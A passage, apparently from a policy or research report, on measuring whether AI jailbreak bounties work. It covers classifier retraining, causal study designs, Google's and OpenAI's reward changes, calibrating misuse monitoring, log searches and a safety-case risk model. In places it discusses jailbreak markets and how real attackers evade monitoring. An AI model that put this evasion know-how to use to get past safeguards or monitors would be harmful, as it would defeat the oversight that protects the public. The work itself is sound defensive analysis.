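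The 15-fold reduction is the better measure of whether the fix lasts, but the researchers had prepared the variants in advance and nobody attacked the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might find ways around it. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the retraining used requests from the same collection as the refusal test, which probably made the increase look smaller.

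Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its first classifier trial, dividing the prompts by date into two halves. Training a new classifier on variations of the earlier half reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days. Dividing the prompts by date is more realistic than dividing them at random. But participants had written the later prompts to beat the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how they would have adapted to the new one.

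Later work has focused on keeping up with changing attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, so researchers can test a detector on attacks newer than its training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a classifier that learns from unusual prompts, and reports that its performance varied by only 0.4% either way as it learned. Ming and colleagues found that the classifier failed to adapt to two new kinds of harmful content that looked like ordinary text.

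Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. Each update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These are the company's figures. They leave out the time before anyone noticed the threat, which is the part a bounty could shorten.

Fast repair also works only if attackers need the jailbreak for longer than the repair takes. Anthropic assumes that someone building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but acknowledges that a short session might be enough to make a useful plan. A ten-day repair would interrupt work that takes weeks or months, but would come too late to stop a short session.

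### Reports that lead to no fix

A report can be worth paying for even if no quick fix follows, because it may expose a weakness in the design or persuade the developer to delay a release. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers because Cunningham and colleagues had found two general ways past the old ones. Patching individual prompts would not have fixed the underlying weakness. The first replacement needed about 50% more computing power than the old system, though the production version needed less than a twentieth as much. Anthropic's staff might have found the same weaknesses without the bounty.

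A jailbreak report can also lead to a model being withdrawn. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), US officials learned in June 2026 that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently jailbroken Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. The withdrawal prevented misuse through the jailbreak but also stopped all legitimate public use. Anthropic described the problem as potentially narrow and disputed the evidence. CNAS recommends that government agencies reproduce a reported attack and its variants, and assess the danger, before deciding how to respond.

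In both cases, somebody acted on what they had learned. A developer should write down in advance which results would delay a launch, and should also keep a dated list of the decisions it changed because of reports. In the invented programme, the three flaws whose fixes failed could still lead to entries on that list, for instance if the developer postponed a launch because of them.

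## Comparing outcomes with and without the bounty

To estimate whether a bounty makes attackers succeed less often, a developer has to compare what happened with the bounty to what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the developer needs a stand-in, such as an earlier period, another product or a randomly chosen group. Counts of additional flaws and durable fixes don't measure this effect.

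The comparison needs an outcome that a developer can measure with or without a bounty. This could be the hours a hired team needs to break in, the success rate of a fixed automated attack, or the number of confirmed cases of misuse. The number of reports to the bounty is unsuitable because it rises from zero whenever a bounty opens. A developer that already runs a bounty can compare the number of reports before and after raising the reward, but this shows only the effect of the increase.

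### Designs from weakest to strongest

The weakest design compares the outcome before and after the bounty opens. Suppose a hired team needs an average of 10 hours to break a chatbot's cyber safeguards in the six months before and 16 hours in the six months after. Crediting the bounty with all six extra hours assumes that nothing else affecting them changed. That is almost never true for AI models, since a developer may replace both the model and its classifiers within six months. The comparison can also mislead because a developer is more likely to open a bounty after an unusually bad few months, and the next few would probably have been better even without the bounty.

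An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after the bounty starts. The team attacks the system every month for a year before the bounty and a year after, and the developer extends the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the bounty. If the time needed was already rising by half an hour a month, only the rise beyond that counts as an effect of the bounty. This design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. A new classifier launched in the same month would look like an effect of the bounty. The bounty's effect may also be slow, and so hard to detect, because participants need time to find flaws and staff need time to fix them. The developer should therefore write down in advance whether it expects a sudden jump or a gradual change of slope.

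Comparing a product or harm domain covered by the bounty with one that isn't can remove the effect of changes common to both, a method called difference in differences. Suppose a developer opens a bounty for cyber jailbreaks but not for chemical ones. If the time needed to find a jailbreak rises from 10 to 16 hours for cyber and from 10 to 13 for chemistry, the bounty's estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 hours. Improvements to the underlying model that strengthen both domains equally cancel out. The estimate is valid only if both domains would have improved by the same amount without the bounty, which is more believable if their times changed by similar amounts in earlier months.

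A developer with several areas to cover can open bounties one at a time in random order. With six areas, it might open one each quarter and compare the areas that have a bounty with those still waiting. The random order prevents the developer from starting where it expects the most improvement. The comparison can still mislead if a bounty in one area affects the others.

The number of areas limits how strong the evidence from this design can be. To test the result, the developer calculates how large the effect would have looked under every other order. Three areas have only six possible orders, so even the most favourable result would come up by chance one time in six. Four areas have 24 orders, just enough for a result below the usual 5% threshold if the developer predicted the direction beforehand, and five areas have 120.

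Randomly assigning people is stronger still, because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody can measure. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could choose whom to invite by lottery, then compare how many jailbreaks people in each group published or reported elsewhere. It could also offer a random half of its participants $15,000 and the other half $35,000 for the same finding, then compare the hours they worked and the serious flaws they found.

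An experiment that offers two groups different rewards depends on the groups not influencing each other. But participants may compare offers, and someone with the low offer could pass a jailbreak to a friend with the high one. The developer could remove the unfairness of unequal offers by paying everyone the higher amount after the round closes, but this would work only once, because later participants would expect it.

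Neither experiment measures whether the safeguards improve, since everyone attacks the same system and one person's report can strengthen it for all. To measure this, the developer can randomly assign testers to two copies of the system. One copy has all the fixes from the past year, and the other lacks those that the overlap test attributes only to the bounty. If the developer fixes flaws by retraining a classifier, it has to train two versions from the same starting point and exclude the flaws found only through the bounty from one version's training data. The testers don't know which copy they have, and the developer records how long they take to break in.

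A lab with a single product can run this last experiment, which makes it the best choice for most developers. It measures how much the bounty's fixes delay an attacker, but not whether real attackers give up or turn to another company's model. To measure outcomes in the live product, a lab with two or three products will usually have to use a time series with a comparison domain, because it has too few areas for randomizing their order to help.

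Experiments that vary the reward need many people. In Anthropic's first trial, 45% of the people invited became active. If a developer invited two groups of about 200 people each, it would have an 80% chance of detecting that a higher reward had raised this share to 59%. The same experiment would have almost no chance of detecting an effect on the number of very serious jailbreaks found, because participants find so few.

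### Fixes and people that cross over

The cyber and chemistry comparison can underestimate the bounty's effect if the two domains share a classifier. Suppose that without the bounty both figures would have risen from 10 to 11 hours. Fixes from the bounty add five hours to the cyber figure. They also add two hours to the chemistry figure, because they retrain a classifier that screens questions in both domains. The developer observes 16 hours in cyber and 13 in chemistry, and estimates an effect of three hours from the difference. The true effect is five hours in cyber and two in chemistry.

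The underestimate is largest for the best fixes, those that protect every domain equally, which appear to have no effect. A narrow patch that blocks one cyber prompt leaves chemistry unchanged, so the comparison captures its full effect. A developer that relied on this comparison could therefore favour the bounty that produced the narrower repairs.

The developer can measure the spillover by attacking the chemical safeguards on copies of the system with and without each cyber fix, then add it back to the estimate of the bounty's effect. This is one of the control tests it should run anyway. If it doesn't screen everything with one system, it could also pick a comparison domain that has its own classifier. Using another company's model as the comparison avoids the shared classifier too, but that company may change its model at any time without explaining the change.

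The comparison can also exaggerate the effect if a bounty or a higher reward draws work away from the comparison domain, leaving it worse than it would otherwise have been. Staff who are busy repairing cyber flaws may neglect chemistry. If both domains have bounties and the developer raises the reward for one, participants may leave the other.

### Google's reward study

The most careful published study of a change to a bounty is *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), which concerns ordinary security flaws. It combined a time series with a comparison group, using Google's private records. Everyone who wrote it was affiliated with Google Research.

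In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. The programme's rewards had barely changed since 2013. They rose most for Tier 0, the targets where a flaw would have global impact, and stayed the same for the lowest tier. The researchers counted distinct confirmed bugs from January 2023 to December 2024. The main programme had 957, from 487 people, and two programmes whose rewards had not changed had 367, from 199 people. (The paper's monthly averages imply about 927 bugs in the main programme, a negligible difference.) The two comparison programmes covered abuse of Google's products and flaws in its open-source software. Very few people moved between them and the main programme.

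The treated programme received an average of 35.4 bugs a month before the increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of 37%. The table gives the researchers' main statistics. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there had been no real change.

| Statistic | What it measures | All bugs | Tier 0 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in monthly average | Whether later months had more bugs | +12.9 (95% interval 3.9 to 22.0), p = 0.007 | +3.0, p < 0.001 |
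| Discontinuity | Whether the count jumped in July 2024, given the trend on each side | +10.1 (−8.0 to 28.2), p = 0.27 | +2.3, p = 0.03 |
| Kink | Whether the monthly count began to grow faster | −11.0 (−30.1 to 8.0), p = 0.25 | +1.0, p = 0.38 |
| Chow test | Whether separate trend lines before and after fit better than one line | p = 0.004 | p < 0.001 |
| Elasticity | Percentage rise in bugs for each 1% rise in the average reward paid | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

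For all bugs, these results are weaker than the 37% suggests. The change in the average ignores any existing trend. The discontinuity estimate accounts for such a trend by fitting separate lines to the months before and after July 2024 and measuring the gap between them at that point. The interval for that gap includes both zero and a jump twice as large as the rise in the average. The Chow test is good evidence that the pattern changed, but it doesn't distinguish a jump from a change of slope or identify a cause.

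The comparison programmes also grew by 11%, from 14.9 to 16.5 bugs a month. Relative to them, the treated programme grew by 23%. If every bug is an independent event, the 95% interval around that figure runs from a 6% fall to a 61% rise. Wang and colleagues also calculated the monthly gap between the programmes, then repeated the calculation as if each comparison programme in turn had been the one with higher rewards. The gap widened only for the programme that actually had them. With three programmes, this would happen by chance one time in three, and they offer it only as a visual check.

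The rise in Tier 0 bugs is much clearer. The published figures imply about six in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after, a tenfold increase in the monthly rate, with a 95% interval of roughly fourfold to thirtyfold. The higher reward may not have caused all of this increase. The discontinuity estimate for Tier 0 is the most significant of four estimates for different groups of bugs, and a standard correction for running four tests raises its p-value from 0.03 to 0.11. Google also redrew its reward table in July 2024, and the old table had no column called Tier 0. If reviewers became more willing to put bugs in that tier, part of the increase is relabelling. But the number of bugs that reviewers marked as having exceptional merit also rose, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, so relabelling is less likely to explain the whole increase.

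Elasticity here is the percentage increase in the number of bugs divided by the percentage increase in the average reward per bug. The number of bugs rose by 37% and the average reward by 177%, which gives an elasticity of 0.21. Google's monthly payments rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, so each extra bug cost it roughly $11,500, although the later bugs were also more valuable on average. For Tier 0, the number of bugs rose by about 900% and the average reward by about 124%, which gives an elasticity of 7.24. The interval for this estimate is very wide because it depends on those six early bugs. The researchers calculated the interval by repeating the calculation on 500 random samples from the data.

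The average payment is an awkward measure because it depends on which bugs people happen to find. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76% even though the advertised rewards stayed the same.

Much of the change came from a small group who joined after the reward increase and found far more bugs than earlier newcomers had. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same. People who had taken part before also found more Tier 0 bugs. The share of bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications, fell by half. In absolute numbers, that works out to a drop from about ten a month to seven. An AI developer that raised its reward for universal jailbreaks might similarly receive fewer reports of hijacked agents, so it should count both kinds of report.

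In October 2024, Google moved its cloud products, which had accounted for about 40% of the main programme's bugs, into their own programme. This complicates the study because the launch may have attracted attention regardless of the rewards. When Wang and colleagues excluded all cloud bugs, leaving 500 bugs from 266 people, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still did. This check is also flawed, because in December 2024 Google gave a large grant to a few of the main programme's best researchers, which drew them away from their usual work.

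The researchers ended the comparison at six months because too much changed afterwards. AI tools for finding bugs spread in 2025, and other companies raised their rewards. Google also added AI products to its abuse programme, so that programme no longer worked as a control. Tier 0 bugs tapered off later in 2025, perhaps because people had already found the easier ones.

The study is good evidence that higher rewards can bring in more of the most valuable reports. But Google had a bounty both before and after July 2024, so the study compares higher rewards with lower ones rather than a bounty with no bounty. It also counts bugs rather than harm. Wang and colleagues leave open whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs.

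The elasticities are also hard to apply to AI bounties. Anthropic's maximum reward rose by 133% between 2024 and 2026. An increase of that size would bring 28% more jailbreaks if the elasticity were 0.21, and more than ten times as many as before if it were 7.24. Universal jailbreaks are probably more like Tier 0 bugs than ordinary ones, because few people can find them, but that is a guess.

### Rewards and competition between programmes

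Google's overall elasticity agrees with an earlier estimate from many smaller programmes. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) studied HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which include more than 50,000 valid reports. Ng worked for HackerOne. In their models, raising the logarithm of the average reward by one unit adds between 0.68 and 0.79 valid reports a month. Dividing by the median programme's four valid reports a month gives an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.20.

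Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers are motivated mostly by things other than money, such as reputation and experience. That may be true of the typical participant, but they had no reliable data on severity and think this made their estimate of the response to price too low. If their data were like Google's, an average over all reports would hide a much stronger response for the few most valuable ones. HackerOne's programme managers told them that the best researchers respond to price but beginners hardly do.

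Both HackerOne studies found that reports decline as a programme ages. Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme receives about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year. A drop in reports during the first year is therefore normal and is little evidence that the product has become safer. If a developer raises its reward soon after opening a bounty, reports could still fall.

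The two studies disagree about whether new programmes take reports from old ones. Maillart and colleagues found that each additional programme launched in a month was associated with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports to every existing programme. Older programmes lost fewer reports than newer ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. In the version of their model that allows for lasting differences between programmes, the loss shrinks to zero for a programme about 16 months old.

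Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of new programmes. They argue that the earlier result could be biased because organisations may launch bounties when existing ones are receiving many reports. But that would make launches and reports rise together, which would hide competition rather than falsely suggest it.

To get round the problem, Sridhar and Ng used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how many companies launch bounties but should have no other influence on reports. They chose the number of data breaches made public in the previous nine months, which might persuade boards to pay for a bounty. Their main estimate is that each new programme reduces an existing one's reports by 0.07 a month, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.09. Ten new programmes in a month could therefore reduce the median programme's four reports by about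 half, or not at all. An interval this wide gives no reason to reject what Maillart and colleagues found.

Competition is probably a bigger problem for AI safety bounties, because few people can break the best classifiers. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026, some of Anthropic's participants may have switched. A drop in the number of jailbreaks Anthropic received that summer would therefore not show that its safeguards had improved. A developer should keep a dated list of rival launches and reward changes, and ask participants which other programmes they work on. If the extra reports would otherwise have gone to a rival, the public also gains less than the developer does.

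### Rare incidents and null results

Even a perfect comparison can be inconclusive if there are few incidents. Suppose a developer confirms ten serious misuse incidents in the year before it opens a bounty and five in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the 15 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either year. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to five, in either direction, would then be 0.30. So even though incidents fell by half, the drop is weak evidence that the bounty reduced misuse.

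The same numbers are no evidence that the bounty failed. The 95% interval for the later rate runs from 13% to 160% of the earlier rate, so the bounty could have prevented most of the incidents, or incidents could have become more common.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To have 80% power to detect a halving in incidents between two periods of equal length, a developer needs about 46 incidents in the first period and 23 in the second. (The similar figure of 49 given earlier for discovery rates comes from a slightly different approximation.) If there were ten incidents a year before the bounty, each period would have to last more than four and a half years. With only one year on each side, the study would detect a true halving about one time in five.

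Smaller effects would take too long to detect. The invented programme prevents an estimated 1.5 incidents a year. If there would otherwise be ten a year, that is a 15% reduction, and detecting it would require about 640 incidents in the first period, which would take 64 years to accumulate. The programme could therefore be well worth its cost without causing a detectable change in the developer's incident statistics.

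A small study can also overstate the effect when it finds one. With 15 incidents in total, only a split of 12 to 3 or wider is statistically significant. A developer that found a significant reduction would therefore report that incidents had fallen by at least 75%, even if the true reduction was 50%.

A developer that has many years of records and knows the old rate almost exactly only needs to run the bounty for as long as about 23 incidents would be expected to take at that rate. Several developers could also pool their data. Measuring a more common outcome, such as testers' partial successes, is usually more practical. One persistent person can cause several incidents, and treating those as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so the developer should count people or groups instead.

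Before the study starts, the developer should decide how small a reduction in incidents would still justify the bounty, and afterwards it should publish the whole confidence interval, because "no significant effect" can describe very different results. If incidents fall from ten to five, the developer has learned almost nothing. If they fall from 200 to 196, the interval for the later rate would run from about 80% to 119% of the earlier one, which rules out a reduction of much more than a fifth. Only the second result would support the suspicion that the bounty makes a negligible difference.

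### OpenAI's November 2026 increase

OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to raise its security rewards looks like a chance to repeat Google's study. It would be a natural experiment, in which researchers estimate an effect using a change that somebody made for other reasons. The increase was large enough for such a study. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click, which would earn $51,577 instead of $6,500.

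OpenAI changed several incentives at once, so if reports increase, nobody will be able to tell how much each incentive contributed. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* describes bonuses that multiply the base reward by 1.15 for a high-quality report and by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature, plus another for loyal participants. The figures in OpenAI's top example imply that the loyalty bonus adds another 15%. The bonus for recent features also sends people to newer code, which may have more flaws. OpenAI plans short campaigns with their own bonuses for newly launched features, so surges in reports will tend to coincide with product launches.

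OpenAI is also searching for the same flaws itself. Alongside the higher rewards, it announced a joint effort with Cathedral Systems, a security company whose staff will test OpenAI's defences using its models. In a similar earlier exercise, a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers used its coding tool Codex to investigate suspected flaws and prepare fixes, according to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). If the new effort succeeds, outsiders will have fewer flaws left to find, which could hide an effect of the higher rewards. New models could instead increase the number they find, by helping them search faster or by adding products with flaws of their own. AI-written submissions will inflate the raw count, so the comparison should include only confirmed, distinct flaws.

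The timing wasn't random either. *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) links the increase to growing worries about AI-assisted attacks. If OpenAI acted because it expected more attacks, the number of flaws people found and exploited might have changed that autumn regardless of what it paid.

A smaller problem is that some of the higher payments go to earlier reports. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will apply the new ranges to reports it has yet to reward and top up bounties from the previous 30 days. The average payment, calculated by month, will therefore rise before the announcement. Sorting reports by submission date and using the reward OpenAI advertised on that date would avoid this.

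Finding a comparison group is difficult. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is the obvious candidate because no change to its rewards was reported, but it had only six rewarded findings by mid-2026, and its participants may leave for the better-paid security programme. Another option is the security programme's less serious findings, which would give more data and fall outside the announced increase for medium, high and critical ones. But researchers could switch to more serious flaws, as they seem to have done at Google, and OpenAI's staff might start grading borderline reports differently. To check the grading, OpenAI could mix old and new reports, remove the dates and have someone grade them all again.

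There may also be too few findings to detect a change. Up to March 2026, OpenAI's security programme rewarded nearly twelve findings a month. If the higher rewards increased that by 37%, as happened at Google, comparing the six months before and after the rewards rose would give only about an even chance of detecting the increase. Comparing a full year before and after would raise the chance to about 80%, but OpenAI is likely to release several new models in that time.

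OpenAI's previous increase, in March 2025, had similar problems. It raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000. Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* reports that OpenAI also offered temporary bonuses until 30 April, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* lists continuous red-teaming among the measures announced alongside the increase. The higher maximum applied only to exceptional findings, so researchers looking for ordinary flaws had little reason to change what they did. A year later, the average security payout was still about $590.

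The planned campaigns could produce better evidence than the increase. If OpenAI launches 20 features in a year, it could pick ten at random, offer a bonus for flaws found in those, and compare the number of serious flaws that people report in each group. Some participants would switch from the other ten features to the ones with a bonus, which would exaggerate the effect. OpenAI could estimate by how much if it offered no bonuses in some randomly chosen months.

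## Measuring misuse by real users

A bounty's most important effect would be on severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help. These attacks are too rare for counting them to reveal that effect. Suppose there would be one a century without the bounty and one every two centuries with it. The chance of a year without an attack is then 99.0% without the bounty and 99.5% with it, so such a year is almost no evidence that the bounty works. Even 50 years without an attack would be only 1.3 times as likely with the bounty as without it.

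A developer therefore has to count events that precede harm and happen more often. It can count jailbreaks that customers use in live traffic, jailbreaks that people publish or sell, and confirmed incidents of misuse. It can also measure how long people exploited a flaw before somebody reported it. Each of these measures tracks harm only under certain conditions.

### What each indicator assumes

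Many people jailbreak models out of curiosity, so a developer measuring harm from jailbreaks in live traffic should count only exchanges in which the user asked for something dangerous and got a useful answer. It should also grade those answers. In Anthropic's public challenge, passing answers scored about 31% lower for detail than answers from an unguarded model, going by the averages in Anthropic's safeguards report. Anthropic thinks this is largely because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, which a real attacker might not do.

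The number of published jailbreaks tracks harm if the jailbreaks work and malicious users look in the same places as the developer. Anthropic pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and to look for leaked access keys from customers it has exempted from its classifiers. Somebody with such a key doesn't need a jailbreak, so a count of jailbreaks would miss their misuse. A bounty's confidentiality agreement can lower the count, but that reduces risk only if the jailbreaks don't keep circulating in private.

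The price of a jailbreak may be more informative than the number on sale. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice attacker, defined as someone with less than $30,000, could afford them. Anthropic's top reward is $35,000, so someone with an excellent universal jailbreak could earn more by reporting it than by selling it to one such novice. Selling to several buyers might earn even more, but each extra buyer could report the jailbreak and claim the reward. Partly for this reason, Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to get a secret jailbreak by buying one. It planned to compare the market value of universal jailbreaks with its rewards, since a higher market value could undermine the bounty. However, a rising price could mean either that jailbreaks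 are scarcer or that more people want them.

The length of time attackers used a flaw before somebody reported it indicates harm if they gain more the longer they have access. This is plausible for a project that needs weeks of help, but not for one that needs a single session. The average time in use can also mislead when a bounty is new. If participants report flaws that attackers have used for a year and that nobody would otherwise have reported, the average rises even though the bounty is ending the longest-running misuse. The developer should therefore also estimate how many flaws are in use at any one time.

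Confirmed incidents, in which staff have verified that a malicious user got serious help, are the closest of these indicators to harm. But most of them will be minor, and their number tracks severe harm only if minor and severe misuse have similar causes. A bounty for biological jailbreaks could prevent a catastrophe without changing the number of fraud cases, so the developer should count only incidents in the domain that the bounty covers. Changes in the count also reflect changes in misuse only if the share of incidents that come to light stays the same. If publicity about the bounty makes customers more likely to report misuse, confirmed incidents will rise even if misuse doesn't.

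### Calibrating the monitoring

To estimate misuse from live traffic, a developer has to know how much its monitoring misses. Bounty participants can help measure this because the developer knows they are attacking. In May 2025, Anthropic said it would run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty's systems to continuously assess how well they identify people who get past its defences. These classifiers don't have to respond instantly, so they can be more powerful than the ones that block text in real time. The safeguards report doesn't give the share of attacks the monitoring classifiers caught.

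Suppose that participants carry out 50 successful attacks and the monitoring catches 40, or 80%. Over the same period, it flags 12 successful attacks by customers. If it catches the same share of customers' attacks, the total is

12 / 0.8 = 15

so about three went unnoticed. With only 50 known attacks, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 66% to 90%, which gives a total between 13 and 18. The true range is wider because the 12 is also subject to chance.

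The 12 must exclude false alarms. If the monitoring wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless exchanges, a million exchanges will produce about 100 false alarms, far more than the real attacks. Staff therefore have to review the flagged exchanges before anyone does the division.

Calibration also lets the developer compare periods when its monitoring caught different shares of attacks. If the monitoring caught 60% of known attacks last year and flagged nine customers' attacks, the estimated total was also 15. The number of flags has risen by a third since then, but the estimate of misuse hasn't changed.

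The estimate of 15 is probably too low, because real attackers, unlike participants, have reasons to hide. Participants have permission to attack and can send a hundred suspicious messages in an afternoon. A real attacker could lose their account or be reported to the police, so they may spread their requests over several accounts, mix them with ordinary work and stop once they have what they need. The developer also knows which questions participants will ask, and may have tuned its monitoring to those subjects. But some real attackers will copy well-known jailbreaks, which may be easier to catch than the new ones participants invent.

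Browser data also suggest that outside researchers and real attackers can target different parts of the software. Atefi and colleagues found that the Firefox component most common among exploited flaws was relatively rare in outsiders' reports. In Chromium, a single component was the most common in both groups. This evidence is weak because there were so few exploited flaws to compare.

A developer can make its calibration more realistic by giving participants a reason to avoid detection. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when the monitoring would have banned them, letting them keep working, and adding time to their results for each ban, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account. A bounty could instead pay a bonus for each jailbreak that the monitoring doesn't flag. If the monitoring then catches nine of the participants' 30 attacks, the catch rate is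 30%, and dividing the 12 flagged attacks by that rate gives an estimated total of 40. The developer should publish both estimates, 15 and 40, because it doesn't know how many of its malicious customers try to hide.

### Searching past logs

When a participant reports a flaw, the developer can search its stored conversations to see whether anyone had already used it. Searching for the exact text of the reported attack would find only copies, so the search should also cover the variants that testers wrote to check the fix. Staff remove matches from bounty participants and the developer's own testers, then judge whether the remaining users got dangerous help. For each flaw, they record the first use, the last use and the number of users. To estimate how much the search misses, the developer can hide some known attacks among the stored conversations and count how many the search finds.

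Earlier use shows that malicious users could find a flaw, but the benefit of fixing it depends on whether they would have exploited it later, which is factor U in the formula for a bounty's effect. The developer can estimate U by logging failed attempts to use the attack after the fix. In the invented programme, six of the additional flaws had durable fixes. If malicious users try to exploit two of them in the following year, U is about 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.78. Using 0.33 instead of the earlier guess of 0.5 lowers the estimate of prevented incidents from 1.5 to 1.0 a year. The new estimate may be too low, because people are less likely to share a jailbreak that has stopped working.

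A developer can search only the conversations it has kept. If a flaw existed for 200 days before somebody reported it, and the developer deletes conversations after 30 days, a search covers only 15% of the period. Assuming people used the flaw at a constant rate, finding no uses in those 30 days is compatible with up to one use every ten days, or about 20 over the whole period. If a third of traffic comes from business customers whose contracts forbid the developer to store their conversations, the upper limit rises to about 30.

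Keeping all conversations for longer would make the searches more informative, but it would also expose more private conversations to leaks, court orders and curious staff. A developer could keep only the conversations that its monitoring flagged. That would protect most users, but it would delete records of the attacks that the monitoring missed, which a log search is most needed to find. A better option would be to start each search within hours of a report, before more logs expire, and to automate it so that staff read only the matches.

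The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy quoted in its safeguards report mentions "any necessary retention of logs" for monitoring and for responding to jailbreaks, but doesn't specify how long logs should be kept. Anthropic may keep data from its bounty indefinitely. If it deletes customers' conversations sooner, it could test a new monitoring system on old bounty attacks but not on customer traffic from the same period. A developer in this position should record the catch rate and the number of flagged customers while it still has both sets of data.

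### From attack effort to estimated risk

A developer can also estimate severe harm with a model. Clymer and colleagues use one in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Their example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. They estimate the risk in four steps:

1. A red team, which can include bounty participants, attacks the safeguards. The developer records how many harmful requests each person gets answered and how long it takes.
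2. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist before giving up and how much damage a success would do.
3. Experts estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time, both without any assistant and with an unguarded one. For the unguarded assistant, they also use tests of what the model can do.
4. The developer adds the time spent evading safeguards. If an attacker would need 20 weeks with an unguarded assistant and has to spend another ten on jailbreaks, they reach the same chance of success after 30 weeks.

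The risk that the assistant adds each year is then

Added risk = a × D × ∫ [p_guarded(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, p is the chance of success after time t, and f describes how attackers differ in the time they will spend. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve for an unguarded one, apparently by mistake.) The guarded curve comes from the unguarded one:

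p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, Q is how many they would make per week with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the time it takes to get those requests past the safeguards.

The developer can estimate a bounty's effect by measuring E(r) on two copies of the system, one with the bounty's fixes and one without. In the invented example below, ten people a year attempt the harm and all give up after 30 weeks.

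| Situation | Weeks left after evading safeguards | Chance of success | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30 | 0.1% | 0.01 | None |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Safeguards without the bounty's fixes | 20 | 0.3% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Safeguards with the bounty's fixes | 15 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The bounty's fixes cost each attacker another five weeks, which halves the added risk from one success every 50 years to one every 100.

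Anthropic avoided this kind of estimate in its safeguards report, published the same month as the safety case. It argued that the risk of AI helping people to make such weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". Instead, it identified how people would be most likely to use AI to make these weapons and tried to put significant obstacles in their way. Clymer and colleagues call their own estimate "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none.

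Anthropic's objection is strongest against the absolute figures. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks, and if the experts' estimate is ten times too high, so is every figure in the last column. But the bounty still halves the added risk, because the number of attempts and the damage per success affect both versions equally. The halving does depend on how long attackers persist and how their chances grow with time. An attacker willing to spend five years on a project would hardly be affected by five more weeks of jailbreaking. A developer should therefore publish the relative reduction as its main result and give the absolute risk as a wide range.

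The model also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that lets everyone easily evade the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case separately. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because attackers need time to benefit from the jailbreak. Their hypothetical developer has promised to respond within one month, so it acts in time. The three months depend on the example's parameters, so a real developer would have to run the simulation with its own. Anthropic set itself a similar limit of 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could materially weaken its argument. Neither limit would help if attackers could cause the harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question.

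A bounty provides suitable data for this model only if its testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues want testers to be more skilled than novices on average, and to have the same resources, including money to buy jailbreaks. Testers shouldn't own shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a launch they would profit from. If testers are less capable or less motivated than real attackers, the model will underestimate the risk.

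### Bounties and data breaches

Researchers can test bounties more directly in ordinary security, because data breaches are common enough to count. There is little good evidence that bounties reduce breaches. *Does the Outsider Help?* found that adopting a bounty increased breaches overall but reduced them at highly risk-averse firms. One possible reason for the overall increase is that bounties attract malicious hackers as well as helpful ones.

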